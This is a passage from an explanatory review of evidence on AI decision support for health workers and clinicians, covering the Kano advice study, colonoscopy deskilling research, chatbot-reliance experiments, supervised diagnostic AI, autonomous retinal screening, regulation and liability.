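Three academic physicians from Kano's university and teaching hospital also reviewed the plans for 59 patients, with two physicians reviewing each case. They had four years of postgraduate training in family and community medicine but had not met the patients. The researchers chose cases where the on-site physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change, for better or worse, after the advice. The results show how the on-site and academic physicians judged the same plans, but because of this selection they don't represent all patients.

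| Effect of the advice in the 59 cases | Academic physicians, from notes | Physicians who saw the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with a treatment error | −15.8 points | −3.6 points |
| Plans that risked short-term harm | −12.5 points | −5.0 points |
| Plans that risked long-term harm | −8.4 points | −6.5 points |
| Judged less harmful than the other plan | +25.4 points | −7.1 points |

All four of the academics' results are statistically significant, but none of the on-site physicians' are. With 59 patients, the on-site physicians could have missed a moderate benefit. The two groups disagreed most clearly about which plan was less harmful. The academics strongly favoured the revised plan, while the on-site physicians slightly favoured the original.

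When the researchers read through the cases, most of the disagreement seemed to come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The advice led workers to do more about it, and the academics expected more benefit from this than the on-site physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academics, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risks better. Their other explanation is that the on-site physicians, who had talked to the patients, may have known that treating blood pressure would not solve the problem that brought them in, was not their priority or was unlikely to last.

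The researchers had instructed the model to address high blood pressure only if there were signs of a severe heart condition, "as it is a low priority", but it put blood pressure first for the woman with a painful joint. The researchers had also told it that return visits were rare. A single prescription does little for a condition that needs years of treatment, so the on-site physicians had good reason to expect a small benefit in these clinics. The academics' view would be more convincing where someone follows up with patients, as the lay workers in Lesotho did by visiting homes repeatedly and supplying pills.

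Reviewers who see only notes may also reward a plan for being thorough, whether or not it suits the patient. But their assessments aren't always favourable. When Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the plans for the wider group of patients, its ratings showed only a small reduction in harm that could have been due to chance, much like the on-site physicians' ratings.

### What the workers thought

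In 95% of visits, workers said the advice had helped them provide better care, although they were not treating the patients. In the final survey, 17 of 19 workers said they trusted the advice, and all 19 wanted to use the model in future.

They reported an error in only 0.5% of visits, but each report required a written explanation. In the final survey, 10 of 18 respondents agreed that the advice had contained errors. A health ministry that relied on error reports to judge a similar tool could therefore wrongly conclude that it made almost no errors.

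The workers may have had good reasons to like the tool, since it could reassure them or remind them of something they knew. But they could not see whether its advice matched the physician's decision, so their approval is weak evidence that it improved their own decisions. Raman and colleagues cite the Kano study as an example of this problem and argue that only data on real outcomes can show whether users' favourable opinions reflect better care.

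### Two clinics, an older model and no treatment

The workers knew that their plans would not affect anyone, so they may have been less careful about which advice they accepted. They also had no reason to increase the clinic's sales and faced no pressure from patients who wanted a particular medicine. In an ordinary clinic, these pressures could make overprescribing more common, leaving more errors for the advice to correct.

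Outside the study, the worker would have referred the patient to a physician in 77% of cases. The results therefore apply mostly to patients beyond a worker's usual scope, and less to the simpler cases that extension workers are meant to treat. This makes them relevant to understaffed public clinics where no physician is available. For many patients in the study, the most important question was whether advice helped the worker recognise the need for referral. The researchers planned to compare workers' referral decisions with the physicians', but the 2026 paper reports no result for this comparison.

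Both clinics were private and had more staff than most public ones. Sautmann and colleagues also describe the workers as better trained than average and note that the study took place outside the malaria season. Less trained workers might gain more from the advice because they make more mistakes, or gain less because they collect poorer information and are worse at judging it.

GPT-4 is also far behind current models. A stronger model could make more difference in Kano than in Nairobi, where most of the red-alert advice was already good. If every recommendation had been useful and workers had still followed 37% of them, they would have made about 1.4 useful changes per patient instead of 0.7, and no harmful ones.

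In the World Bank version of the paper, Abaluck and colleagues conclude that language-model support is "not yet a public health priority" in low- and middle-income countries. That is a fair judgement of the tool they tested, but a study of two clinics and an older model is too limited to show whether the conclusion holds for newer tools or for places where patients can return for treatment.

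## Studies of skill loss and skill gain

The studies in Nairobi and Kano looked at what health workers did when they had advice. Neither could show whether months of using a tool change what a worker can do without it. The best evidence on that comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the live video. Colonoscopy suits research on skill loss because the software is easy to switch off and hospitals already record how often doctors find adenomas.

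### Fewer adenomas after AI arrived

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. The centres then used it on some days and not on others, as part of a larger trial. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years' experience on average.

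Before the software was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The decline could matter to patients, because those whose doctors find adenomas more often are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

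The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when the software was on and 22.4% when it was off. A trial confined to the months after AI was introduced would have suggested that AI helps, although the detection rate before then was higher than both. Budzyń and colleagues think this may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that the idea is hard to support without knowing whether the doctors in those trials' comparison groups had also been using AI. She notes that across 44 trials, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it.

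The Polish researchers suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and paid less attention without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the software was on, and another in which physicians got worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. Lapses of attention seem a more likely cause than lost knowledge, since three months is a short time to forget a skill practised for decades. A habit of waiting for the software to mark something could form much faster, and might be easier to break.

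### Other changes in the Polish clinics

The mix of patients may have changed as well as the software. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the four centres gave the freed places to patients on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The doctors were not necessarily busier overall, because these patients took the places of screening patients.

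The later patients were slightly younger than the earlier ones, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, and the doctors found adenomas in only 15% of people under 60, compared with 36% of older people. More of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they divided age only into under 60 and 60 or over. For more than a third of patients, they did not know the reason for the examination.

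The result with AI also casts some doubt on skill loss as the explanation. If AI improves detection and the patients were otherwise similar, detection with the software on should have been above 28.4%, but it was 25.3%. The doctors may have become so much less attentive that the software could not make up for it, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the difference may be due to chance.

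The five women doctors account for about two-thirds of the decline in detections. Their detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women started with an unusually high rate, and such rates tend to fall by themselves. There is no obvious reason why a doctor's sex should matter. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest declines. Zhou adds that the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

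The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed, going from 0.062 to 0.063 per colonoscopy. This is only mildly reassuring, because advanced adenomas are rare and the study could have missed a change of almost half in either direction. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors with AI may practise spotting growths less and attend more to other parts of the examination, which is not necessarily harmful. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and the field now needs rigorous trials.

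### Detection held up in Japan and Norway

A longer study at one Japanese hospital found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years after the hospital put detection software in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running tally of detection. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors took part. In examinations without AI, doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced kept improving, while the others showed no significant change.

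The doctors could have improved through ordinary practice over three years, which could hide some skill loss. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so it cannot separate the effect of practice from the effect of AI. It also excluded examinations by beginners. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, calls the results "robust evidence" against skill loss but notes that the study team included developers of the software.

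Henry and East (2026) raise a different concern in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*. They point out that doctors in the Japanese study found more large adenomas and more cancers without AI than with it. Cancers made up 1.8% of findings without AI and 0.7% with it, and the most abnormal adenomas made up 4.6% without AI and 3.0% with it. They suggest that the software may distract doctors with tiny, harmless growths.

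*Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from the Japanese team, argues that the numbers were small and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the matching had missed. The cancers averaged about two centimetres across, so doctors would hardly need software to see them. Part of the difference also looks smaller in the raw counts, with 79 of the most abnormal adenomas found without AI and 72 with it, in equal numbers of patients. The percentages appear to be shares of all the growths found, so finding more small growths with AI would lower them even if the doctors missed nothing serious. The difference in cancers, 31 against 16, is harder to dismiss. This dispute is mainly about what doctors miss while using AI, but it also shows that a steady adenoma detection rate can hide a change in what they find.

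In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested skill loss more directly by taking the AI software away. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in total, some before they had the software, some with it and some after it was removed. The table shows the share of patients in whom the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

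| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. After its removal, neither group differed clearly from its own starting level. The less experienced doctors' unadjusted rate was higher than at the start, but their patients were older by then, and adjustment removed almost all of the difference. Three of these seven doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. That phase came about 17 months after the first on average, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss in this group too.

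The Norwegian estimate rules out a decline among the experienced doctors as large as the one the Polish study estimated, but not a smaller one. The Norwegian study, unlike the Polish one, counted only polyps of 5 mm or more, so its results would not show a decline in finding smaller polyps.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. If AI makes doctors less attentive but they recover after they stop using it, both results could be right. A clinic where the tool fails every few days is more like the Polish centres than the Norwegian ones.

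### After ten minutes with a chatbot

Experiments outside medicine can randomly assign people to have a tool and then lose it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each experiment, half or slightly more of the participants worked through fraction problems or reading questions with access to GPT-5, which already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more questions. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

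| Experiment | Correct without AI: had AI earlier / never had it | Skipped: had AI earlier / never had it |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass this test with the chatbot's help. In the second experiment, they tested everyone beforehand without AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in that experiment could have been due to chance.

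In the second experiment, the 61% of chatbot users who said they had mostly asked it for answers later got 65% of the questions right by themselves. Those who had asked for hints or explanations got 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group, although the groups had scored similarly on the first test.

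People don't forget how to do fractions in ten minutes. Those who used the chatbot had missed some practice, and Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers also changed how long they expected a problem to take. This is closer to a loss of effort than a loss of skill. The effect might be weaker in a clinic, where a patient's health gives the worker a reason to try. But a clinical officer who is used to getting advice within three seconds might have less patience for examinations when the network is down.

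The experiments cannot show whether the effect lasts even an hour, since the test came immediately. Liu and colleagues cite longer studies that found similar effects in students. In one, by Bastani and colleagues, high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it, but a version designed as a tutor reduced the harm.

No similar randomised experiment with clinicians appears to exist. The Norwegian study is the nearest equivalent, but all its doctors went through the phases in the same order. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review that described the mammogram experiment, found that only the Polish study provided direct evidence on clinicians' unaided skill after exposure to AI.

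### When a tool may teach

The most encouraging evidence comes from doctors who learned colonoscopy with AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors in Poland who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. Each had done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. In the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each doctor then did alone, without AI, those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%.

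That difference is based on 6,000 patients but only six doctors, and the researchers did not randomly assign the doctors to their training. One especially careful doctor in the AI group could account for much of the difference. The doctors trained with AI also seemed to take about a minute longer to inspect the bowel, though inspection times were missing for 38% of patients. Orzeszko and colleagues think the frequent alerts taught these doctors to look thoroughly.

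*Charting a Course for AI in Medical Education* (Cottingham, 2026) mentions a study in which radiology residents made fewer errors when they examined X-rays with AI. That would count as a gain in skill only if they also made fewer errors without AI. Laurah Turner, who directs AI in education at the University of Cincinnati's medical school, told Cottingham that the radiology and Polish studies are too different to compare. She said a matched comparison of ways to use AI in training "hasn't actually been done yet".

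In Nairobi, officers with AI Consult got fewer red alerts at the start of visits over time, and the researchers thought the officers had learned from earlier warnings. But nobody tested the officers without the software.

Some tools give their users more to learn from than others. When colonoscopy software marks a spot on the screen, the trainee can study it and learn what an adenoma looks like. AI Consult gives a reason with its warning, which an officer can remember when she sees a similar patient. The blind-sweep scanner hides the ultrasound picture and gives only a result, so a midwife could use it for years and learn nothing about reading scans.

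### Never learning the skill

People who train with AI may never acquire some skills, a risk called never-skilling. Ke and colleagues discuss it in a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine*, and Cottingham summarises three ways they think it could happen. A student who always gets the answer from AI may never learn to work it out herself. She may also not learn when to trust the AI and when to check it. And she may stop noticing gaps in her own reasoning, so she doesn't realise she needs help.

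Liu's team proposes introducing AI in stages. Students would first have to show that they can reason through cases alone. They would then practise finding and correcting the AI's mistakes, and only later use it with patients, learning when to rely on it. Turner is less cautious. Her college uses AI exercises from the first year, and her team watches how students use each new tool. She thinks AI harms learning when it replaces a student's effort, and may help when it demands effort.

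No study settles which approach is better. *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, a comment by Monnerat, a deputy editor of *The Lancet*, points out that direct evidence of cause and effect in clinical trainees is still lacking. Ke and colleagues also acknowledge this, and their argument relies on research about learning in general and on experiments in other subjects.

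Never-skilling can affect experienced clinicians as well as students. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) points out that a clinician with long general experience may still be a beginner with a particular kind of case. This applies to many workers in task-shifting, such as a midwife with 20 years' experience who is new to ultrasound, or a lay worker who has spent years weighing children and is new to treating high blood pressure. According to education research described in the paper, guidance that helps beginners can become unnecessary or distracting once they have learned the subject. A tool that gives a worker the same amount of help in her fifth year as in her first may therefore be badly suited to teaching her.

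### What midwives and clinical officers could lose

No published study appears to have tested task-shifted workers without their tool after months of use and compared them with similar workers who never had it. The Kano study comes closest, because the workers wrote a plan without help for every patient. But they all had the tool, so any change in those plans over the five months would be hard to interpret. The Lesotho trial did not test what lay workers could do without their tablet computers after a year of treating patients with them.

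The colonoscopy studies have little bearing on a midwife who has never read an ultrasound picture, since she has no such skill to lose. She could, however, lose the skills she already uses to assess a pregnancy. Before the scanner arrived, she felt the woman's abdomen to find how the baby was lying, measured the height of the womb and asked about the last period. The blind-sweep software tested in Lusaka and Chapel Hill still requires the height of the womb, so she would keep practising that measurement, but it does not require her to feel for the baby's head. If she stops doing so, the clinic may be worse off than before when the scanner's battery is flat.

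She may also never learn when to doubt the scanner, because she needs feedback to learn this. If the scanner reports a head-down baby late in pregnancy and the baby she later delivers comes feet-first, she has some reason to suspect a mistake, although babies do turn. She gets much less feedback on estimates of gestational age. Labour can start weeks early or late, so a birth that does not match the predicted date does not show that the scan was wrong. If women give birth at a distant hospital, she may get no feedback.

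Clinical officers have more to lose because, like the Polish colonoscopy doctors, they already have skills that could fade. But looking for growths on a video is one continuous visual task, while an officer's work involves conversation, physical examination and many kinds of judgement. AI Consult also comments after the officer has typed something, so the officer still does part of the work first. Officers might lose less than the Polish doctors did, or lose things that are harder to measure, such as the habit of considering a second diagnosis.

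Without measurements, health services must rely on opinions, which differ on how serious the risk is. Nam, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, asked 37 Australian clinicians, developers, health leaders and patients about the biggest barrier to AI in diagnosing eye disease. Five mentioned overreliance, three of them health leaders. One leader worried that people would get "a bit blasé about re-checking". Clinicians most often mentioned cost.

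Clinics could collect evidence cheaply from the times when their tools fail, such as the network failures that interrupted AI Consult in Nairobi. If officers' notes from these interruptions got worse over the months, that would be a sign of growing dependence, provided the clinics had similar patients each time and recorded when the tool was down.

### Safeguards and how far anyone has tested them

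The most common proposal is regular practice without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule periods of work or simulation without AI, and to track doctors' results with and without it separately. No trial has compared doctors who do and do not have such sessions, but the colonoscopy studies provide a rough test. In the Polish centres, doctors worked without AI in 47% of colonoscopies after it was introduced, far more than any schedule of occasional practice would require, and their unaided detection still fell. In the Japanese hospital, half the rooms had no AI, and detection did not fall. If the Polish decline was real, working without AI is not enough by itself, and doctors may also need feedback on what they miss.

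Practice without AI is also harder to arrange in task-shifting. A doctor experienced in colonoscopy can give good care with the software off, but a midwife who cannot read a scan would have to go back to cruder ways of dating the pregnancy. Her practice without AI would have to cover the skills she can use alone, perhaps on a day when a visiting supervisor can check her findings.

Another proposal is for people to decide before they see the advice. The Association of American Medical Colleges describes guidance that medical students should think for themselves before checking AI. In the skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues, primary care doctors who answered first deferred to the AI less, but their final accuracy was about the same. Nobody seems to have tested whether doing so preserves skill over months. Answering first would at least give a clinic a continuous record of unaided decisions,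 though workers who know that advice is coming may put less thought into their first answer.

*Flight rules for clinical AI*, which draws lessons from aviation, goes further and suggests that clinicians should perhaps have no access to AI until they have basic competence. Liu's team proposed a similar first stage, and neither proposal has been tested. A health ministry that made midwives learn to read scans before giving them a blind-sweep scanner would lose most of the benefit of task-shifting. It could reasonably require competence in older skills instead, such as examining the abdomen and recognising danger signs.

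Exercises in finding AI's mistakes would be easier to add to a short course. *From authoring to editing* proposes one for medical students, who would check AI-written notes of simulated visits for errors and omissions. It includes ways to assess the students but reports no results. The Pakistani doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI still did worse when given flawed advice, so such training may have limited effect.

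The best-tested safeguard is to have the tool give hints instead of full answers. Bastani and colleagues' tutor reduced the harm to high school students' learning in a randomised trial, and the people in Liu and colleagues' experiment who asked for hints later did about as well as those who never had AI. A tool for clinical officers might ask what else could cause a headache late in pregnancy before it names pre-eclampsia. That delay could be dangerous in an emergency, so the tool would still have to give urgent warnings immediately.

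The midwife could use the scanner to practise examining by hand. She could feel the baby's position and write it down, then scan and compare the software's result with her own. This would take little time and keep the older skill in use. Because the software detects position well, she would also get a fairly reliable answer after every examination, which midwives without a scanner rarely have until the birth. If the results differ, she would have a reason to repeat both checks before deciding whether to send the woman to hospital. Nobody appears to have tested this either.

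## Supervision, referral and responsibility

The 2008 WHO guidelines make organising such safeguards a condition of task-shifting. They ask a country to define the competencies each role requires, train and certify workers to that standard, provide regular supportive supervision by someone competent in the task, and keep a referral system working for patients the workers can't treat. Kenya reviewed these recommendations when it wrote its own rules. *The development of task sharing policy and guidelines in Kenya* lists a nationally endorsed framework and an efficient referral system among the recommendations.

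Software can help with supervision and referral by testing a nurse on practice cases, showing a supervisor what the nurse did and flagging patients who need a hospital. But a ministry still has to decide which tasks the nurse may do, and flagged patients still need transport. Few of the referrals in the ePOCT+ trials led to a hospital admission.

AI also complicates certification. An examiner has to decide whether a nurse must pass with the tool, without it, or both. If she can scan only with the software, her certificate applies only when she uses it, and she may need a new test after a major update.

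### Who checks the advice

Under the strictest form of supervision, a clinician reviews every case before the patient acts on the advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) describes two services that do this. At K Health, a chatbot interviews the patient and suggests diagnoses, but a physician must review the case before the patient gets a prescription. At the telehealth company Alan, a general practitioner has 15 minutes to rate each reply from a chatbot called Mo, and can edit it or take over the conversation. Such services can grow only as fast as their supply of doctors, which is a serious limit where doctors are scarce.

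A supervisor can instead check a sample of cases afterwards. Aravind Eye Hospital in India uses software to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, had US ophthalmologists grade photographs from about 1% of the patients screened at 45 sites. A sample of that size can reveal a fault across the whole network but probably not at one clinic. If a clinic screens 2,000 people a year and 15% of them need referral, the ophthalmologists would see photographs of about 20 people, three of whom need referral. Software that misses one case in ten would catch all three 73% of the time.

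Supervisors can also review only the cases a tool passes to them. India's village health workers can ask questions of ASHABot, a WhatsApp chatbot. According to Vedadi and colleagues, questions it can't answer go to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. This saves the nurse-midwives time, but they don't see the wrong answers the chatbot gives when it doesn't pass a question on.

In Penda's clinics in Nairobi, the clinical officer is the only person who checks the advice during the visit. This is cheap and fast, but its safety depends on the officer's judgement, and the workers in Kano were barely better than chance at picking out the useful advice. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography* (Bennett, Wild and colleagues, 2026), a British position statement on heart ultrasound, recommends that health professionals keep the final decision. It also warns that AI guidance may let people take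 scans without the knowledge to recognise a poor image or a serious abnormality. Leaving the final decision to someone without that knowledge gives patients little protection.

Some AI tools report a result without a clinician reviewing it. The main example is retinal screening in primary care, where deployed programmes have published data on what happens to patients after screening.

### When a physician signs off later

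Reviewing every case would be easier if the physician did not have to be available during the consultation. Vedadi and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, tested this with a system called g-AMIE. It interviews a patient by text, while a separate program checks each reply and removes any diagnosis or treatment advice for that patient. The system then writes a case note and a draft message with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician reads these with the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for another consultation.

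The experiment used 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with a physician early in independent practice. All three had to leave the advice to the reviewing physician, who did not know which of them had done the interview.

| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
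|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice during the interview | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnoses | 7% | 17% | 20% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68% | 43% | 35% |

The reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in about four cases and made them worse in 13. The edits helped the human groups more often, perhaps because those groups had left more to correct. The reviewers reliably removed facts that the system had invented, but independent physicians judged that they had not edited the message to the patient appropriately in 43% of cases. Bainbridge's objection to human checking applies here, since the reviewers were correcting a system that may have been better at diagnosis than they were. A physician's signature shows who is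 accountable, but in this experiment it did not reliably improve the decision.

Review also took about 60% as long as a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician who only reviewed cases could cover about 1.7 times as many patients as one who saw them directly. That would help a district with one doctor, but nurses who can treat most patients by themselves would help far more. Reviewers found the work demanding, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long, and they wanted a way to contact the patient directly.

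Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who had no special training in text consultations or in withholding advice. Nobody could examine the patients, although the actors playing them could report some findings. The study also had no group in which a nurse practitioner worked with the AI, which would have been closer to task-shifting.

### Retinal screening without a reader

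In retinal screening, clinic staff photograph the back of each eye, and software reports whether the patient should see an eye specialist. The FDA authorised the first such system, IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore), in 2018. The system is "autonomous", meaning that no physician reviews the images at the point of care, and its manufacturer reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. In the authorisation trial of 900 primary care patients, the software detected 87.2% of people with more than mild disease and cleared 90.7% of the others, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that a programme at nine Thai primary care sites detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease and cleared 95.4% of other patients.

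These figures apply only to photographs the software can read. In the American trial, it could read the photographs of 96% of patients, but several working programmes have done much worse. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reviewed six programmes. Four reported how many images were unreadable, and the share ranged from none to 58%.

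Eye drops that widen the pupil help a great deal in getting readable images. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (2023) describes a US primary care programme in which 45% of 1,052 patients needed the drops and, after their use, 91.7% of all patients had readable images. Yun (2024), a family physician in Ohio, reports that his practice began offering the drops because so many of its photographs were unreadable to the software. A clinic that plans for a camera and a two-minute test may therefore also need drops, time for them to work and someone trained to give them.

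Patients without a readable image usually need a referral, as do those with a positive result. In the programme with 1,052 patients, the software flagged 138 of the 965 people whose images it could read, and 27.5% of them, about 38 people, were flagged correctly (American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening*). A clinic relying on the software alone would have to refer those 138 and the 87 without a readable image, 225 people in total, to find the 38 and any disease among the 87. In this programme, people also re-read every image, which could spare many healthy patients a referral.

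Software that accepts bad photographs can do more harm than software that rejects them, because a patient with a cataract and a reassuring result has less reason to see a specialist than one whose test failed. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes an Indian community health centre where human graders could not read images of 50 of 686 eyes, 21 of which had cataracts. The software gave a result for 46 of the 50. Overall, it missed about a fifth of the disease that needed referral and found only about a quarter of cases of swelling at the centre of the retina.

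A tool that looks only for retinopathy may miss other treatable eye diseases. *Screening for diabetic retinopathy at a health centre in South Africa* reports that an optometrist referred 79 people to an ophthalmologist. Of the 25 whose outcomes were known, seven had retinopathy, 11 had glaucoma and seven had cataracts. The outcomes for the other 54 were unknown, so the programme could not tell how many people had reached the specialist.

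### Who reaches the specialist

Most of the evidence suggests that AI screening gets a larger share of referred patients to an eye specialist. The table uses the figures that Leigh and colleagues collected.

| Programme | Unreadable images | Attended with AI | Attended without AI or with a later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young people, US (randomised) | 0% | 64% | 22%, referred without screening |
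| Rwanda (randomised) | Left out | 51.5% | 39.6%, result after 3–5 days |
| China | Left out | 78% | 58%, human grading |
| US primary care | 29% | 55% | 19%, referred without screening |
| US remote grading programme | 35% | 36% | 12%, human grading |
| Thailand | 58% | 89% | 71% or 77%, human grading |

The review gives both figures for the Thai comparison group. On average, attendance was 1.89 times as high with AI (95% interval 1.18 to 3.03), but Leigh and colleagues rate the certainty as low. Some programmes added reminders or telephone calls to the AI, which could account for much of the gain. The review states that one more patient completes a referral for every four screened, but this should be for every four referred, a much smaller group.

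The trial in young people shows how this measure can mislead. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports that 16 people in the AI group saw an eye specialist, all of them among the 25 whom the software had flagged. In the comparison group, all 83 people were referred and 18 saw a specialist, but none of the 18 had diabetic eye disease. AI screening therefore made better use of the specialists' time, with about the same number of visits.

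The Rwandan trial is the most useful for deciding whether a person should check AI results before patients receive them. AI assessed every participant. Half of those it flagged received their results immediately, and the rest received them three to five days later, after a human grader had checked the images. Attendance was 12 percentage points lower in the group that waited, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

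At those rates, having a person check the images before patients get their results could reduce the number who reach a specialist. Suppose 100 people need treatment. If software catches 80 of them and the clinic tells them immediately, about 41 would reach the specialist, compared with about 40 if a perfect human reader caught all 100 but took several days. A clinic can also do both, by giving patients the software's result during the visit and having a specialist re-read the negative images later. Staff would then have to telephone the patients whose disease the software had missed.

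Nearly half of the Rwandan patients who received an immediate result still did not attend. A retrospective study of 3,745 American adults, reported in The Ophthalmologist's *AI boosts diabetic eye care access*, also found better attendance after AI screening, particularly among African-American patients. According to the study, screening will not improve outcomes across the population unless patients can get specialist treatment afterwards.

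### What regulators allow

US law depends heavily on whether a clinician can check the software's advice. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software is not regulated as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that a health care professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software. The FDA explained the test in September 2022 guidance and loosened parts of it in January 2026. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption, so retinal screening and blind-sweep tools need the FDA's permission.

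This test suits doctors better than it suits the workers in task-shifting. A clinical officer can follow the reasons for a pre-eclampsia warning, but a lay worker might be unable to judge the same explanation.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes more account of the user. It classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale. The manufacturer must build in logging and human oversight, and the clinic must assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, which could be difficult for a health centre with one nurse. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028.

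In January 2024, WHO published guidance on large multimodal models, which can process images as well as text. It recommends that independent auditors assess these models after any large-scale release and publish the effects on different groups of users. The guidance does not bind governments, and many of the health ministries it addresses have few staff to enforce such a rule.

Some regulators now let AI act with little review. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which software from Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled drugs. Physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the software can renew without prior approval. Renewal is a narrower task than diagnosis because a clinician has already chosen the drug. But 250 checks cannot rule out uncommon harm, because even if physicians found no serious errors, the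 true rate could still be as high as about 12 per 1,000.

### Who is liable for wrong advice

If a nurse follows wrong advice from an AI tool and a patient suffers, courts in most countries would ask whether she acted as a reasonable nurse would have in her position. Her employer is usually liable for her mistakes at work, and may also be at fault for giving her a task without proper training or supervision. The tool's manufacturer may be liable if the tool was defective. New EU rules on product liability, which explicitly cover software, apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

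Each of these parties can blame another. The manufacturer can cite its label, as Butterfly could if a midwife relied on its estimate of gestational age to manage a pregnancy. The employer can say the nurse was free to reject the advice. *Equity by design in artificial intelligence for primary care* warns that introducing AI without training, supervision and defined accountability can shift liability onto workers already under strain.

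Logs may add to that pressure. If an officer ignores a correct red alert, the log is evidence that she was warned, and if she follows a wrong one, it is evidence that she could have refused. If she fears blame, she may find it safer to follow an alert she doubts, because she can at least say that the clinic's own system recommended it. Employers who want honest judgement would have to protect workers who override the tool for a sensible, recorded reason.

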